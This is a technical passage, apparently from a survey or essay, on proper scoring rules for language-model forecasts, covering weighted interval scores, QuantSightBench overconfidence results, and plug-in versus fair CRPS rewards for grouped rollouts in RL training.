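One range says nothing about where in it the result is likely to fall. A forecaster can add detail by reporting the median m and K ranges at different levels. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* combines them into the *weighted interval score*:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½).

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the division by α in each interval score. The result is the plain average of the quantile scores at all 2K + 1 levels.

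As the levels fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, this average approaches the CRPS, which is the sum of the Brier penalties over all thresholds. For a threshold t above the result y, every reported quantile above t has t in the gap between itself and y. Each of these quantiles adds a penalty of 2(1 − τ) per unit of that gap, where τ is its level. Their levels run from F(t) to 1, where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution, and adding up 2(1 − τ) over those levels gives (1 − F(t))², the Brier penalty at t. For a threshold below y, the same steps give F(t)², which is also the Brier penalty there.

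The next table shows how fast the average converges for the inflation forecast when the rate is 3.4%.

| Quantiles reported | Average quantile score |
|---|---|
| 50% only | 0.400 |
| 25%, 50%, 75% | 0.310 |
| 10%, 20%, … 90% | 0.266 |
| 1%, 2%, … 99% | 0.243 |
| All levels (CRPS) | 0.241 |

The Forecast Hub's 23 levels give 0.214, because four of them are extra levels in the tails, where this result causes little penalty. Such differences hardly matter for ranking. In the paper's rescoring of 26 models from the 2016/2017 FluSight challenge, the weighted interval score and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in its field.

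The score can also be split into the width of the range, a penalty for forecasting too low and a penalty for forecasting too high. Two FluSight models had ranges of similar width, but the first averaged 0.25 percentage points and the second a worse 0.35, because its penalties were larger. Both models were too cautious. The first model's 80% ranges contained 100% of the results, and the second's contained 88%.

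### Quantiles in the wrong order

A model that writes its quantiles one by one can put them out of order, which statisticians call *quantile crossing*. It might give 2.9 as its 25% quantile and 2.8 as its median, even though a 25% quantile can't be higher than the median.

The quantile score doesn't forbid crossing, but it does penalize it. Suppose the levels are τ₁ < τ₂ and the reports are x₁ > x₂. Swapping the two reports lowers the total penalty by

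2(τ₂ − τ₁)(x₁ − x₂),

whatever the result turns out to be. In the example, the saving is 2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05. A parser can therefore sort the numbers before scoring without making any forecast worse.

Networks that output quantiles directly can also produce quantiles that cross. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) notes that strictly guaranteeing the right order requires either reordering the quantiles afterwards or designing the network so that they can't cross. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) instead adds a penalty for crossing to the training loss. When a language model gives its quantiles as text, sorting them is easier than changing the network or the training loss.

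### Which ranges a score can ask for

"Give a 90% range" is ambiguous, because many ranges hold 90% of the probability. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening each day until it occurs, and the average wait is 10 days. The central 90% range is about 0.5 to 30 days, while the shortest is 0 to 23 days. Under the interval score, the expected penalty is 39.7 for the central range and 43.0 for the shortest, so a model that accurately reports its shortest 90% range scores worse than one that reports the central range.

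A designer can't fix this by finding a score for shortest ranges. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that none exists for broad classes of distributions. One of their examples, retold here as a delivery time, uses two beliefs:

- Under belief A, the delivery takes up to one week with probability 90%, and two to five weeks otherwise. The shortest 90% range is 0 to 1 week.
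- Under belief B, the 90% is spread evenly over the first two weeks, and the rest is the same. The shortest 90% range is 0 to 2 weeks.

A suitable score would have to give "0 to 1" a lower expected penalty than "0 to 2" under belief A. Expected penalties change in proportion to the share of belief B mixed into A, so "0 to 1" still has the lower penalty if that share is small enough. But even a tiny share of B leaves "0 to 1" with slightly less than 90% of the probability, which makes "0 to 2" the shortest 90% range, so the score gives the lower penalty to the wrong answer.

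Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a score could work for smaller classes of distributions, such as mixtures of normal distributions. The problem disappears when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, because the shortest interval and the central interval are then the same.

A range that is only required to hold 90% of the probability isn't elicitable either. But rewarding hits works if the designer fixes the width. If the question is "Which range one percentage point wide is most likely to contain the rate?", a score of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss is strictly consistent, and essentially no other score is.

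Many scores are valid for central ranges. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, among sums of scores for the two quantiles, the interval score is essentially the only one that treats misses above and below alike and doesn't change when the forecast and result shift by the same amount.

Some of the ambiguity returns when outcomes are whole numbers. In another of their examples, a count is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The ranges 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected score of 3 at the 80% level, although their coverage runs from 80% to 100%. Coverage above the stated level therefore does not always mean that the forecaster was too cautious.

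The safest prompt asks for the 5% and 95% quantiles by name.

### QuantSightBench

Qin and Andriushchenko tested how well models produce such ranges. They generated 1,000 numeric questions from news articles, whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter concerned business, finance and technology, and politics was the next largest group. One question was about the size of the silver market's 2025 supply deficit, which was 117.6 million ounces.

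Eleven models answered the questions in three settings. In the zero-shot setting the model received only the question, and in the second it also received a short background text. In the agentic setting it could search about 320,000 news articles and decide when to stop. Each model had to give a median and the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval, but the prompt did not specify that 5% of the probability should lie below the lower bound and 5% above the upper bound.

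None of the models reached 90% coverage in the agentic setting.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Coverage was much lower for large answers. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most covered less than 65%, and several covered less than half.

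Searching helped the open-weight models most. Coverage was about 86% on questions where models searched once and 65% where they did five rounds of searching, probably because models searched longer on harder questions. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but made little difference for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68% when the prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level.

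The models also gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further off. Qin and Andriushchenko take this as a sign that models partly recognize hard questions, but they divided both the width and the error by the true answer, which weakens the evidence. An unexpectedly small answer makes both ratios large, even if the model did not recognize the question as hard.

Some questions test recall as much as forecasting. One was how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035. Countries settled on 300 billion dollars in November 2024. A range that misses that figure shows that the model is overconfident about a fact, but it may not be equally overconfident about the future.

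### The interval score on logarithms

Coverage doesn't measure how far the outcome falls outside the interval, so the benchmark also uses an interval score. Qin and Andriushchenko compute this score from the logarithms of the interval's two ends and of the outcome, so that questions with large answers don't dominate the average.

For the silver question, a range of 80 to 130 contains the answer and, with natural logarithms, receives a penalty of ln(130/80) = 0.49. A range of 120 to 160 misses by 2% and receives 0.29 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.69, so the near miss is penalized only lightly. But a model that mixes up millions and billions and writes 0.12 to 0.16 receives a penalty of about 132.

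Unit errors of that size on one question in twenty would add 6.6 to a model's average score. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 7.00, so their scores may reflect a few enormous misses more than the usual width of their ranges. That would also fit the very poor scores on large quantities.

As with the CRPS, taking logarithms first keeps the score proper. For ranges, this works because any increasing transformation preserves quantiles. If a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of a result above 160, they also think there is a 5% chance that its logarithm is above ln 160. Brehmer and Gneiting give the general form, which replaces each distance x − y with g(x) − g(y) for a strictly increasing function g. The earlier proof still works because the slope 2(Q(x) − τ) is only multiplied by g′(x), which is positive and so doesn't move the minimum. Taking logarithms of the endpoints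 of the shortest range for a number usually doesn't give the shortest range for its logarithm.

The restriction to positive numbers also applies here, both to the result and to the ends of the range. A range of 0 to 5 deaths is infinitely wide on the log scale, even though zero may be a sensible lower bound.

Replacing zero with a small number keeps the score finite but makes it depend on an arbitrary choice. The range of 0 to 5 scores 6.2 if zero is replaced with 0.01, and 22.3 if it is replaced with one billionth. For counts, it is better to add 1 before taking the logarithm, as Bosse and colleagues do. For quantities that can be negative, a designer can use another increasing function, such as ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which is defined everywhere and grows like a logarithm in both directions.

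### Does the overconfidence persist?

Earlier tests showed a larger shortfall. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation puzzles from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition. One puzzle is to estimate how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the models gave ranges for the exponent. Across several small models from 2024 and 2025, ranges stated at 99% confidence contained the answer about 65% of the time.

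Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed the ranges. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the correct answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence, 59% when asked for 95% and 64% when asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only a random part of its own distribution on each attempt and treats that part as the whole. If the part holds 65% of the probability, coverage at the three levels should be about 59%, 62% and 64%, close to what they observed. This is still a hypothesis, and the results would look much the same if the model simply tended to write ranges of a familiar width.

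In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found even lower coverage in newer models. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for population statistics such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models had higher coverage, such as 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning widened the ranges but did not reliably improve coverage.

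The prompt wording may explain part of this result. In one example, the model is asked for "a 95% confidence interval" around a survey percentage. In statistics, that phrase usually describes a survey's sampling error, which is small for a large sample. A model that answered in this sense would give a narrow range that didn't reflect its full uncertainty about the true figure.

Two other benchmarks support this. *OpenEstimate* (2025) asked six models for distributions over real-world quantities and found that these distributions were about as informative as five observations from the data. In *CausalDS* (2026), where AI agents estimate the effects of interventions from data, every model's 95% ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time on both exams, although each run had only 7 or 34 such questions.

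Models from early 2026 were therefore still overconfident on several kinds of question. The overconfidence may be shrinking, because newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage in QuantSightBench than their predecessors, and stronger models have come out since. The shortfall in coverage varies too much between tests for one figure to describe models in general.

*Conformal prediction* is a simple way to correct ranges when past questions have known answers. It measures how far each past result fell outside or inside its range, then moves the ends of all new ranges by an amount that would have given the right coverage. On FermiEval, this brought all the models' coverage close to the stated levels and cut GPT-4o-mini's interval score at the 99% level from 238 to 109. Hobor and colleagues rescaled each range in proportion to its width and also came close to 95%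 coverage in most cases.

The guarantee holds only on average, and only if the new questions resemble the old ones. FermiEval's version adds the same amount to every range, so it can't distinguish the questions that warrant more uncertainty from the rest.

### The interval score as a reward

Training on the interval score could teach that distinction, because the reward depends on the width the model chose for each question. The expected score also gives a strong push against overconfidence. For a 90% range, moving the upper end outward changes the expected penalty at a rate of

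1 − 20 × (probability of a result above that end).

The rate is zero when 5% of answers fall above the range. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 20.9% of answers in QuantSightBench. If half of those misses were above the range, the rate would be about −1.1, so even slight widening would improve the expected score. On the same assumption, the rate for DeepSeek v3.2 would be about −2.9. The rate is at most +1 for a range that is too wide, so the correction is stronger for ranges that are much too narrow.

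Scores from single outcomes are noisy here as well. In the inflation example, the half-width range of 2.67 to 3.33 scores better than the honest one in 63% of cases and much worse in the rest. With few questions, a model could learn to narrow its ranges before the rarer large penalties correct it. Unit errors would add to the problem, since one answer in the wrong unit could outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

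No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on an interval or quantile score for the numbers it writes. Qin and Andriushchenko propose their logarithmic score as a reward, but only as future work. Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scores as rewards in their 2026 experiments, but applied them all to stated probabilities. Khan and colleagues used the ranked score over speedup bands, alongside a reward for picking the exact band. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) rewards a model for giving a single number close to the truth and takes the confidence from a second network that predicts the reward.

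Quantile scores work as a training loss for other neural networks, including the portfolio model mentioned above. Those networks output numbers directly, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each quantile would change the penalty. A language model instead writes its quantiles as text, so policy-gradient training has to find better ones by comparing rollouts.

A designer who tried this would also have to decide whether scoring one interval is enough. QuantSightBench prompts for a median, but its interval score doesn't use it. If that score were the only reward, a model could give any median between the two endpoints without penalty. The weighted interval score would also score the median, and it needs only the three numbers the prompt already requests.

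## The case for treating repeated samples as the forecast

A model can express uncertainty by writing one number per rollout instead of quantiles or a curve. The numbers from many rollouts can together serve as the forecast. Twelve rollouts on next month's inflation might give 2.6%, 3.1%, 3.0%, 3.7% and so on. The share above 3.2% is the forecast probability that inflation will be above 3.2%.

The practical argument is that GRPO already draws a group of rollouts for every training question, so scoring them together adds almost no time. When Park and colleagues scored twelve rollouts per question together, computing the rewards took 83 milliseconds of a 208-second training step.

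Samples can also take any shape. They can form two clusters, skew to one side or include many values of exactly zero, and nobody has to assume anything about the tails. If each rollout gives a figure for both inflation and unemployment, the samples show how the two move together, which separate quantiles for each variable can't.

Some researchers already evaluate models this way. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) ran each method ten times per question and treated the ten answers as draws from that method's forecast. Three language models had a lower average CRPS than three time-series models, which were given the numbers but not the accompanying text.

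Without suitable training, though, the spread of the samples can be badly wrong. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the 70% option in all 200 calls. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models so that their samples match the distribution they state, but the samples are then only as accurate as that distribution. To make the samples match reality, the reward has to depend on outcomes.

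### Rewarding each number separately removes the spread

The obvious reward for a number p is the negative squared error, −(p − y)², where y is the result. If the forecaster's belief has mean μ, the expected penalty is

(p − μ)² + the variance of the outcome.

The variance doesn't depend on p, so every rollout minimizes its expected penalty by reporting μ. In the inflation example, rollouts drawn from the bell curve have an expected penalty of 0.32, compared with 0.16 for rollouts that always report 3.0. Absolute error has the same effect, except that the rollouts converge on the median.

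No other score for a single number solves this. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives a general argument. The penalty for reporting x, averaged over the possible outcomes, is a fixed function of x. If a model samples its reports, its expected penalty is a weighted average of that function's values, which can't be lower than the function's minimum. The model can reach that minimum by reporting the best number every time. Ferro's example is an event with a 25% chance, forecast by a single "yes" or "no". Saying "yes" a quarter of the time gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.375, while always saying "no" gives 0.25.

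Weather forecasters have seen this collapse on a large scale. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first AI weather models, which minimized squared error, produced smoother maps the further ahead they forecast. Squared error penalizes a slightly misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred, so a blurred map scores better. Sets of forecasts from such models also tended to vary too little.

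### Distribution-Aware Reward

Park and colleagues therefore score the whole group. Their method, *Distribution-Aware Reward*, takes K rollouts with predictions p₁ to p_K and treats them as a distribution that gives each prediction a probability of 1/K. The CRPS of that distribution, the average distance from the result minus half the average distance between two draws, is

plug-in CRPS = (1/K) Σ |pₖ − y| − (1/(2K²)) Σ Σ |pₖ − pⱼ|.

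The name *plug-in* refers to using the samples in place of the full distribution.

This gives one score for the group, but training needs a separate reward for each rollout. If every rollout received the group's score, subtracting the group's mean reward would leave them all with an advantage of zero. Park and colleagues instead recompute the score without rollout k. The rollout's reward, its *leave-one-out credit*, is how much including it lowers the group's penalty.

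Suppose three rollouts predict 3, 4 and 8, and the result is 5. The average distance from the result is 2 and the spread term is 20/18 = 1.11, so the plug-in CRPS is 2 − 1.11 = 0.89. Removing only the 3 would raise the CRPS to 1.00, and removing only the 4 or only the 8 would raise it to 1.25.

| Prediction | Squared-error reward | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 |
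| 8 | −9 | 0.36 |

Squared error ranks the prediction of 8 last. Under the group score it ties for first, because it is the only prediction above the result, and without it the other two would form a narrow forecast below the result.

The credits also move training in the right direction on average. The score of the group without rollout k doesn't depend on rollout k's output, so subtracting it as a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged.

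### Results on programs and molecules

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on five datasets. In two, the model read a program and predicted either how long a GPU routine (a kernel) takes to run or how much memory a Python program needs. In the other three, it predicted a chemical property of a molecule, such as solubility, from the molecule's structure written as a line of text. The researchers used twelve rollouts per question in training and averaged 32 samples in testing to get the model's single best estimate.

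The comparison models also started from Qwen3-4B. One was trained to reproduce the correct number as text, using supervised fine-tuning, and another was trained by reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel latency, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | **0.66** |
| Program memory, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | **0.96** |
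| Hydration energy of molecules, typical error (lower is better) | 2.76 | 2.56 | **2.36** |
| Error in the coverage of 90% ranges, all five datasets | 0.15 | 0.42 | **0.03** |

It is slightly surprising that the averages are better, since training on squared error directly targets accuracy. Park and colleagues suggest that errors partly cancel when predictions fall on both sides of the answer. Specialized chemistry models that use the molecule's geometry were still more accurate, with a typical error of 1.48 on hydration energy.

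Simply encouraging variety did not produce the same gains. Adding a bonus for variance to the squared-error reward gave a rank correlation of 0.59 on kernel latency, and a bonus for randomness in the text gave 0.52. Keeping the CRPS but replacing leave-one-out credit with a group-mean version gave 0.62. The correlation rose from 0.59 with 4 rollouts to 0.65 with 8, but only to 0.66 with 12 or 24.

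On some datasets, the spread of the predictions collapsed almost completely under squared error. The squared-error model's memory predictions for a given program had a standard deviation of 0.002 bytes, although they were wrong by about 29,800 bytes on average.

Park and colleagues rescaled each method's spread before measuring coverage, so the coverage error of 0.03 doesn't show that the raw samples had the right width. Other figures suggest that they were too narrow. On kernel latency, the samples from Distribution-Aware Reward had a standard deviation of 0.005 milliseconds, and the average error was 0.011. For a well-calibrated normal forecast, the average error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so an error of 0.011 implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.014, which is what supervised fine-tuning had.

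Kernel latency was also the one dataset where supervised fine-tuning had the better CRPS, at 0.307 against 0.339 (0.411 for squared error). Park and colleagues attribute this to the narrow spread, which led to large penalties on a few hard examples. Without the worst 2% of examples, their method was slightly ahead. But a forecast that looks good only after its worst misses are removed is overconfident, and the CRPS already penalizes tail misses only lightly.

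Their method also raised the share of cases in which the true latency fell between the lowest and highest predictions from the twelve rollouts, from 37.7% to 53.6%. If the true latency and the twelve predictions all came from the same distribution, the true latency would be equally likely to take any of the 13 places in the ranking, so it would fall between the extremes in 11 of 13 cases, or 85%.

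The data may be part of the cause. A given program has nearly the same running time on every run, so once the model has learned an example's answer, the best forecast for it is a single point. With 6,000 training examples, batches of 256 and up to 300 steps, the model could see each example up to about 13 times. Training would then reward confidence that comes from memorizing answers and doesn't carry over to new programs. Park and colleagues did not test questions about future events, which stay uncertain however well the model understands them.

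They also turned off written reasoning in the main experiments. In a separate test on solubility, training with reasoning increased the typical error from 0.73 to 1.01 and the response length from 7 to 2,584 tokens. Most forecasting systems rely on reasoning, so it's unclear how well the results transfer to them.

### The plug-in score favors a narrow spread

The plug-in CRPS itself also pushes toward overconfidence. Its double sum has K² terms, but K of them compare a prediction with itself and are always zero. Only K(K − 1) terms can be positive, so on average the spread term is too small by a factor of

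c = (K − 1)/K = 1 − 1/K.

Samples therefore get too little credit for spreading out. The effect is easy to calculate when the truth is normal with standard deviation σ and the model samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation s. The difference between a sample and the result is then normal with variance s² + σ², and the difference between two samples is normal with variance 2s². The expected penalty is

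√(2/π) × √(s² + σ²) − c × s/√π.

Setting its slope in s to zero gives √2 × s/√(s² + σ²) = c, and so

s = σ × c/√(2 − c²).

With the full spread credit, c = 1, the best s is σ. With a finite group it is always smaller.

| Rollouts | Best standard deviation, as a share of the true one | In the inflation example | Outcomes inside the resulting 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 70% |
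| 8 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 84% |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 87% |

Ferro gives the first three shares. Park and colleagues derive the factor (K − 1)/K in an appendix, where they call their reward "slightly conservative" about spread.

A similar calculation works for any shape of belief. Let Q be the believed probability of a result at or below some threshold, and F the probability that a rollout falls there. By the same distance argument as for the full CRPS, the expected penalty at the threshold is F + Q − 2FQ − cF(1 − F), which is lowest at

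F = ½ + (Q − ½)/c,

cut off at 0 and 1. This describes a model that ignores the lowest and highest 1/(2K) of its belief and samples only from the middle. With two rollouts, it would draw inflation figures only from the middle half of the distribution, 2.73 to 3.27. With twelve, it would leave out about 4% on each side, and its 90% range would cover 82.5% of outcomes.

The same formula applies to yes-or-no questions when each rollout answers "yes" or "no". For an event with a 25% chance, the best share of "yes" answers is 0% with two rollouts, 17% with four and 21% with eight, matching Ferro's figures.

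The incentive against honest sampling is weak in larger groups. In the inflation example, honest sampling raises the expected penalty from 0.299 to 0.339 with two rollouts, but only from 0.243 to 0.244 with twelve. The bias at twelve rollouts is also too small to explain the narrow spread that Park and colleagues found on kernel latency.

### The fair CRPS

The remedy is to divide the double sum by the number of pairs that can actually differ:

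fair CRPS = (1/K) Σ |pₖ − y| − (1/(2K(K − 1))) Σ Σ |pₖ − pⱼ|.

On average over the samples, this equals the CRPS of the distribution they came from, whatever the number of rollouts. Ferro calls a score for samples *fair* if its expected value, over both the samples and the outcome, is lowest when the two come from the same distribution. This definition extends properness from a reported forecast to the process that generates it. A model that could choose each sample might do better by not drawing them at random, but it can't coordinate its choices across separate rollouts because each is generated without access to the others.

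The correction changes the score a great deal when there are few predictions. For predictions of 3, 4 and 8 and a result of 5, the spread term becomes 20/12 = 1.67 and the penalty falls to 0.33.

| Prediction | Plug-in credit | Fair credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Some algebra shows where the fair credits come from. Each is the sum of two parts:

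- how much closer the prediction is to the result than the group's average, divided by K − 1
- how much farther the prediction is from the other rollouts than the group's average, divided by K − 2.

With three rollouts, the second part has twice the weight of the first, so the outlying 8 scores highest by a wide margin. With twelve, the divisors are 11 and 10, so the two parts have almost equal weight.

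The fair credits always add up to zero, so subtracting the group's mean, as GRPO does, leaves them unchanged. Plug-in credits usually have a nonzero sum, and subtracting their mean makes training favor, on average, the spread that is best for K − 1 rollouts instead of K. With twelve rollouts, this lowers the favored share from 0.85 to 0.84. Park and colleagues also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and neither the leave-one-out argument nor the fair correction accounts for that division's effect on the favored distribution.

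### When the samples are all the user gets

The plug-in score is the right one for some purposes. *Ensemble forecasts*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software library, points out that decision-makers usually have only the samples, not the distribution behind them. The library therefore uses the plug-in version by default and offers the fair version for judging the underlying distribution.

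By this measure, samples are an inefficient way to deliver a forecast. If K rollouts are draws from a normal belief, their expected plug-in CRPS is 1 + 1/K times that of the full distribution. With twelve rollouts, the inflation forecast's score rises from 0.226 to 0.244. If the model instead stated its quantiles at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 in a single rollout, those three numbers would score 0.240 when treated as the whole forecast.

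Rare events are harder still. If the believed chance of inflation above 3.8% is 2.3%, there is a 76% chance that none of twelve honest rollouts will land in that range, and the forecast would then give it zero probability. More rollouts help, but each may take thousands of tokens of reasoning.

A designer could also ask for several samples in one response, which would take less compute. The fair CRPS suits separate rollouts, but the plug-in CRPS is the better choice for a list written in one response, because the model can arrange the numbers to improve its score. Ferro cites a result by Bröcker that the plug-in CRPS of a list of K numbers is lowest in expectation when they are the quantiles at 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on. By the same argument, the best numbers under the fair version are the quantiles at 0, 1/(K − 1), 2/(K − 1) and so on up to 1, so the lowest and highest sit at the limits of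 the possible range. With two numbers, the model could write −1,000 and 1,000 and receive no penalty for any outcome between them.

### What goes wrong in small groups

Each extra sample adds to the compute needed for training, so training often uses very few. *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026) notes that practitioners often train with as few as two samples per data point. With so few samples, the plug-in bias is severe, and the fair score has its own weakness.

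With two predictions, the fair CRPS is the distance from the result to the nearer prediction, or zero if the result lies between them. If inflation is 3.4%, predictions of 3.3% and 3.5% get a penalty of zero, and so do −50% and 50%, so a wild prediction can get no penalty in any one group. On average the score still favors honest sampling, because two independent draws from a very wide distribution often land far from the result on the same side. A model whose standard deviation was ten times too large would have an expected penalty of 0.95, compared with 0.226 if the standard deviation were correct.

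Lang and colleagues describe a related problem for groups of any size. Suppose all but one of K predictions equal the result exactly, and the last is off by d. The average distance and the corrected spread term are then both d/K, so the penalty is zero however large d is. Storing numbers at low precision, as is often done in training, makes such ties more likely.

Language models write rounded numbers, so exact ties are common. Suppose three rollouts give 3.4, 3.4 and, because of a misplaced decimal point, 34, and the actual rate is 3.4%. All three fair credits are zero, so training does not discourage the error. The plug-in credits are 4.25, 4.25 and −3.40.

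Lang and colleagues' solution is the *almost fair CRPS*, a weighted average of the two scores:

α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × plug-in CRPS.

They used α = 0.95. In the example with the misplaced decimal point, the credits become 0.21, 0.21 and −0.17, so the mistake is penalized again. The remaining bias is small. With K members, the spread term is multiplied by 1 − 0.05/K, the same factor as in a plug-in score with 20 times as many members. For a group of two, the standard deviation that scores best is 95% of the true one, compared with 38% under the plug-in score.

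### Fair scores in weather models

Weather models provide the largest tests of these scores. Lang and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) developed AIFS-CRPS, an AI model that receives random noise as an extra input, so running it again from the same starting conditions gives a different forecast. They trained a low-resolution version with groups of four forecasts and a high-resolution version with groups of two. The forecasts stayed detailed out to ten days instead of blurring, and they beat ECMWF's physics-based system for most variables and time ranges up to about two weeks. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), ECMWF's AI ensemble system, AIFS-ENS, builds on this model.

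*Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model closer in design to a language model. Each day's global weather is converted into tokens, entries from a fixed vocabulary, and a transformer is trained to predict the next day's tokens from those of the previous two days. Sampling the tokens repeatedly produces a set of different forecasts.

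After this initial training, Li and colleagues tuned the model on the fair CRPS of two sampled forecasts, first one day ahead and then up to two days ahead. They tested it on 1,081 starting dates from 2020 to 2022, sampling eight forecasts for each date. The table gives the fair CRPS and the time needed for eight 15-day forecasts. GenCast, the comparison model, produces each forecast by removing noise in many small steps.

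| | 1 day ahead | 5 days | 15 days | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model before tuning | 0.0602 | 0.1526 | 0.2476 | 25 s |
| Token model after tuning | 0.0584 | 0.1441 | 0.2421 | 25 s |
| GenCast | **0.0510** | **0.1347** | **0.2400** | 452 s |

Tuning on at most two days improved the forecasts at every range up to 15 days. GenCast remained more accurate, but by less than 1% at 15 days, and it took 18 times as long.

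This evidence only partly applies to language models. Both weather teams trained their models by backpropagating the score through the network, as with the quantile networks mentioned earlier, rather than by comparing rollouts. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained their model with GRPO, but the reward was based on hits, misses and false alarms for extreme heat and cold. Neither team used the fair CRPS as a reward in policy-gradient training.

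### Two samples are enough for the Brier score

Samples can also serve as forecasts when the outcomes are names instead of numbers. Each rollout on "Which item will add most to inflation?" would give one answer, and the frequency of each answer would be its forecast probability.

Two samples are enough to estimate the Brier score for a list, 1 − 2p_y + Σp², without bias. The chance that one sample is correct is p_y, and the chance that both give the same answer is Σp². The estimate is therefore

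1 − (the number of correct samples) + (1 if the two samples are the same).

The penalty is 0 if at least one of the two samples is correct, 1 if both are wrong and different, and 2 if both are wrong and identical. Suppose housing, the first item, happens in the earlier example, where the probabilities were 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Two samples are wrong and different 15.5% of the time, and wrong and identical 9.5% of the time. The average penalty is 0.155 + 2 × 0.095 = 0.345, which equals the Brier score of the full list.

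*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses this estimate, written as a reward, to evaluate a model that generates several tokens at once. Users can sample from that model but can't read off its probabilities. To test the measure, the researchers also applied it to ordinary language models, whose log score they could calculate directly. Across models and stages of training, the two measures ranked them almost identically, with a rank correlation of −0.991. (The sign is negative because one measure is a reward and the other a penalty.)

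The same idea gives a simple training reward. A rollout could earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the share of the other rollouts that gave the same answer. If an answer has a true chance q and the model gives it with frequency p, its expected reward is q − p. Training would then raise p when it is below q and lower it when it is above q. The usual reward leaves out the subtraction, so it pushes every rollout toward the most likely answer.

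### No fixed number of samples works for the log score

The log score has no such estimate. Suppose each of n rollouts answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p. The chance of exactly i "yes" answers is a constant times pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The expected penalty is a weighted sum of these terms, so it is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whatever penalty the designer assigns to each count.

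For a "yes" outcome, the Brier penalty (1 − p)² is a polynomial of degree two in p, so two samples are enough to reproduce it in expectation. No fixed number of samples can reproduce the log penalty −ln p, because it grows without limit as p approaches zero, while a polynomial stays finite. The spherical score is bounded, but it contains a square root, so it isn't a polynomial either. With a single sample, the expected penalty is linear in p, which is why rewarding each answer separately fails.

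Estimating the log penalty from a fixed number of samples can badly understate it. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) considers estimating an outcome's probability as the share of samples that match it. If no sample matches, the penalty is infinite. A common fix is to add 1 to both the number of matches and the number of samples, but with twelve samples this caps the penalty at ln 13 = 2.56. An outcome that the model produces 5% of the time should receive a penalty of 3.00.

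Van Opheusden and colleagues avoid the bias by letting the number of samples vary. They keep sampling until one matches the outcome. If this takes N samples, the estimated penalty is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1),

or zero if the first sample matches. The term 1/k appears only if the first k samples all miss, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected penalty is therefore the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k over all k, which is the standard series for −ln p.

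The variance never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.6, but the method needs 1/p samples on average. An outcome with a 5% chance takes an average of 20 rollouts, and one with a 0.1% chance takes 1,000. Sampling continues forever if the model never gives the right answer. In training, the questions where the model was most wrong would need the most samples.

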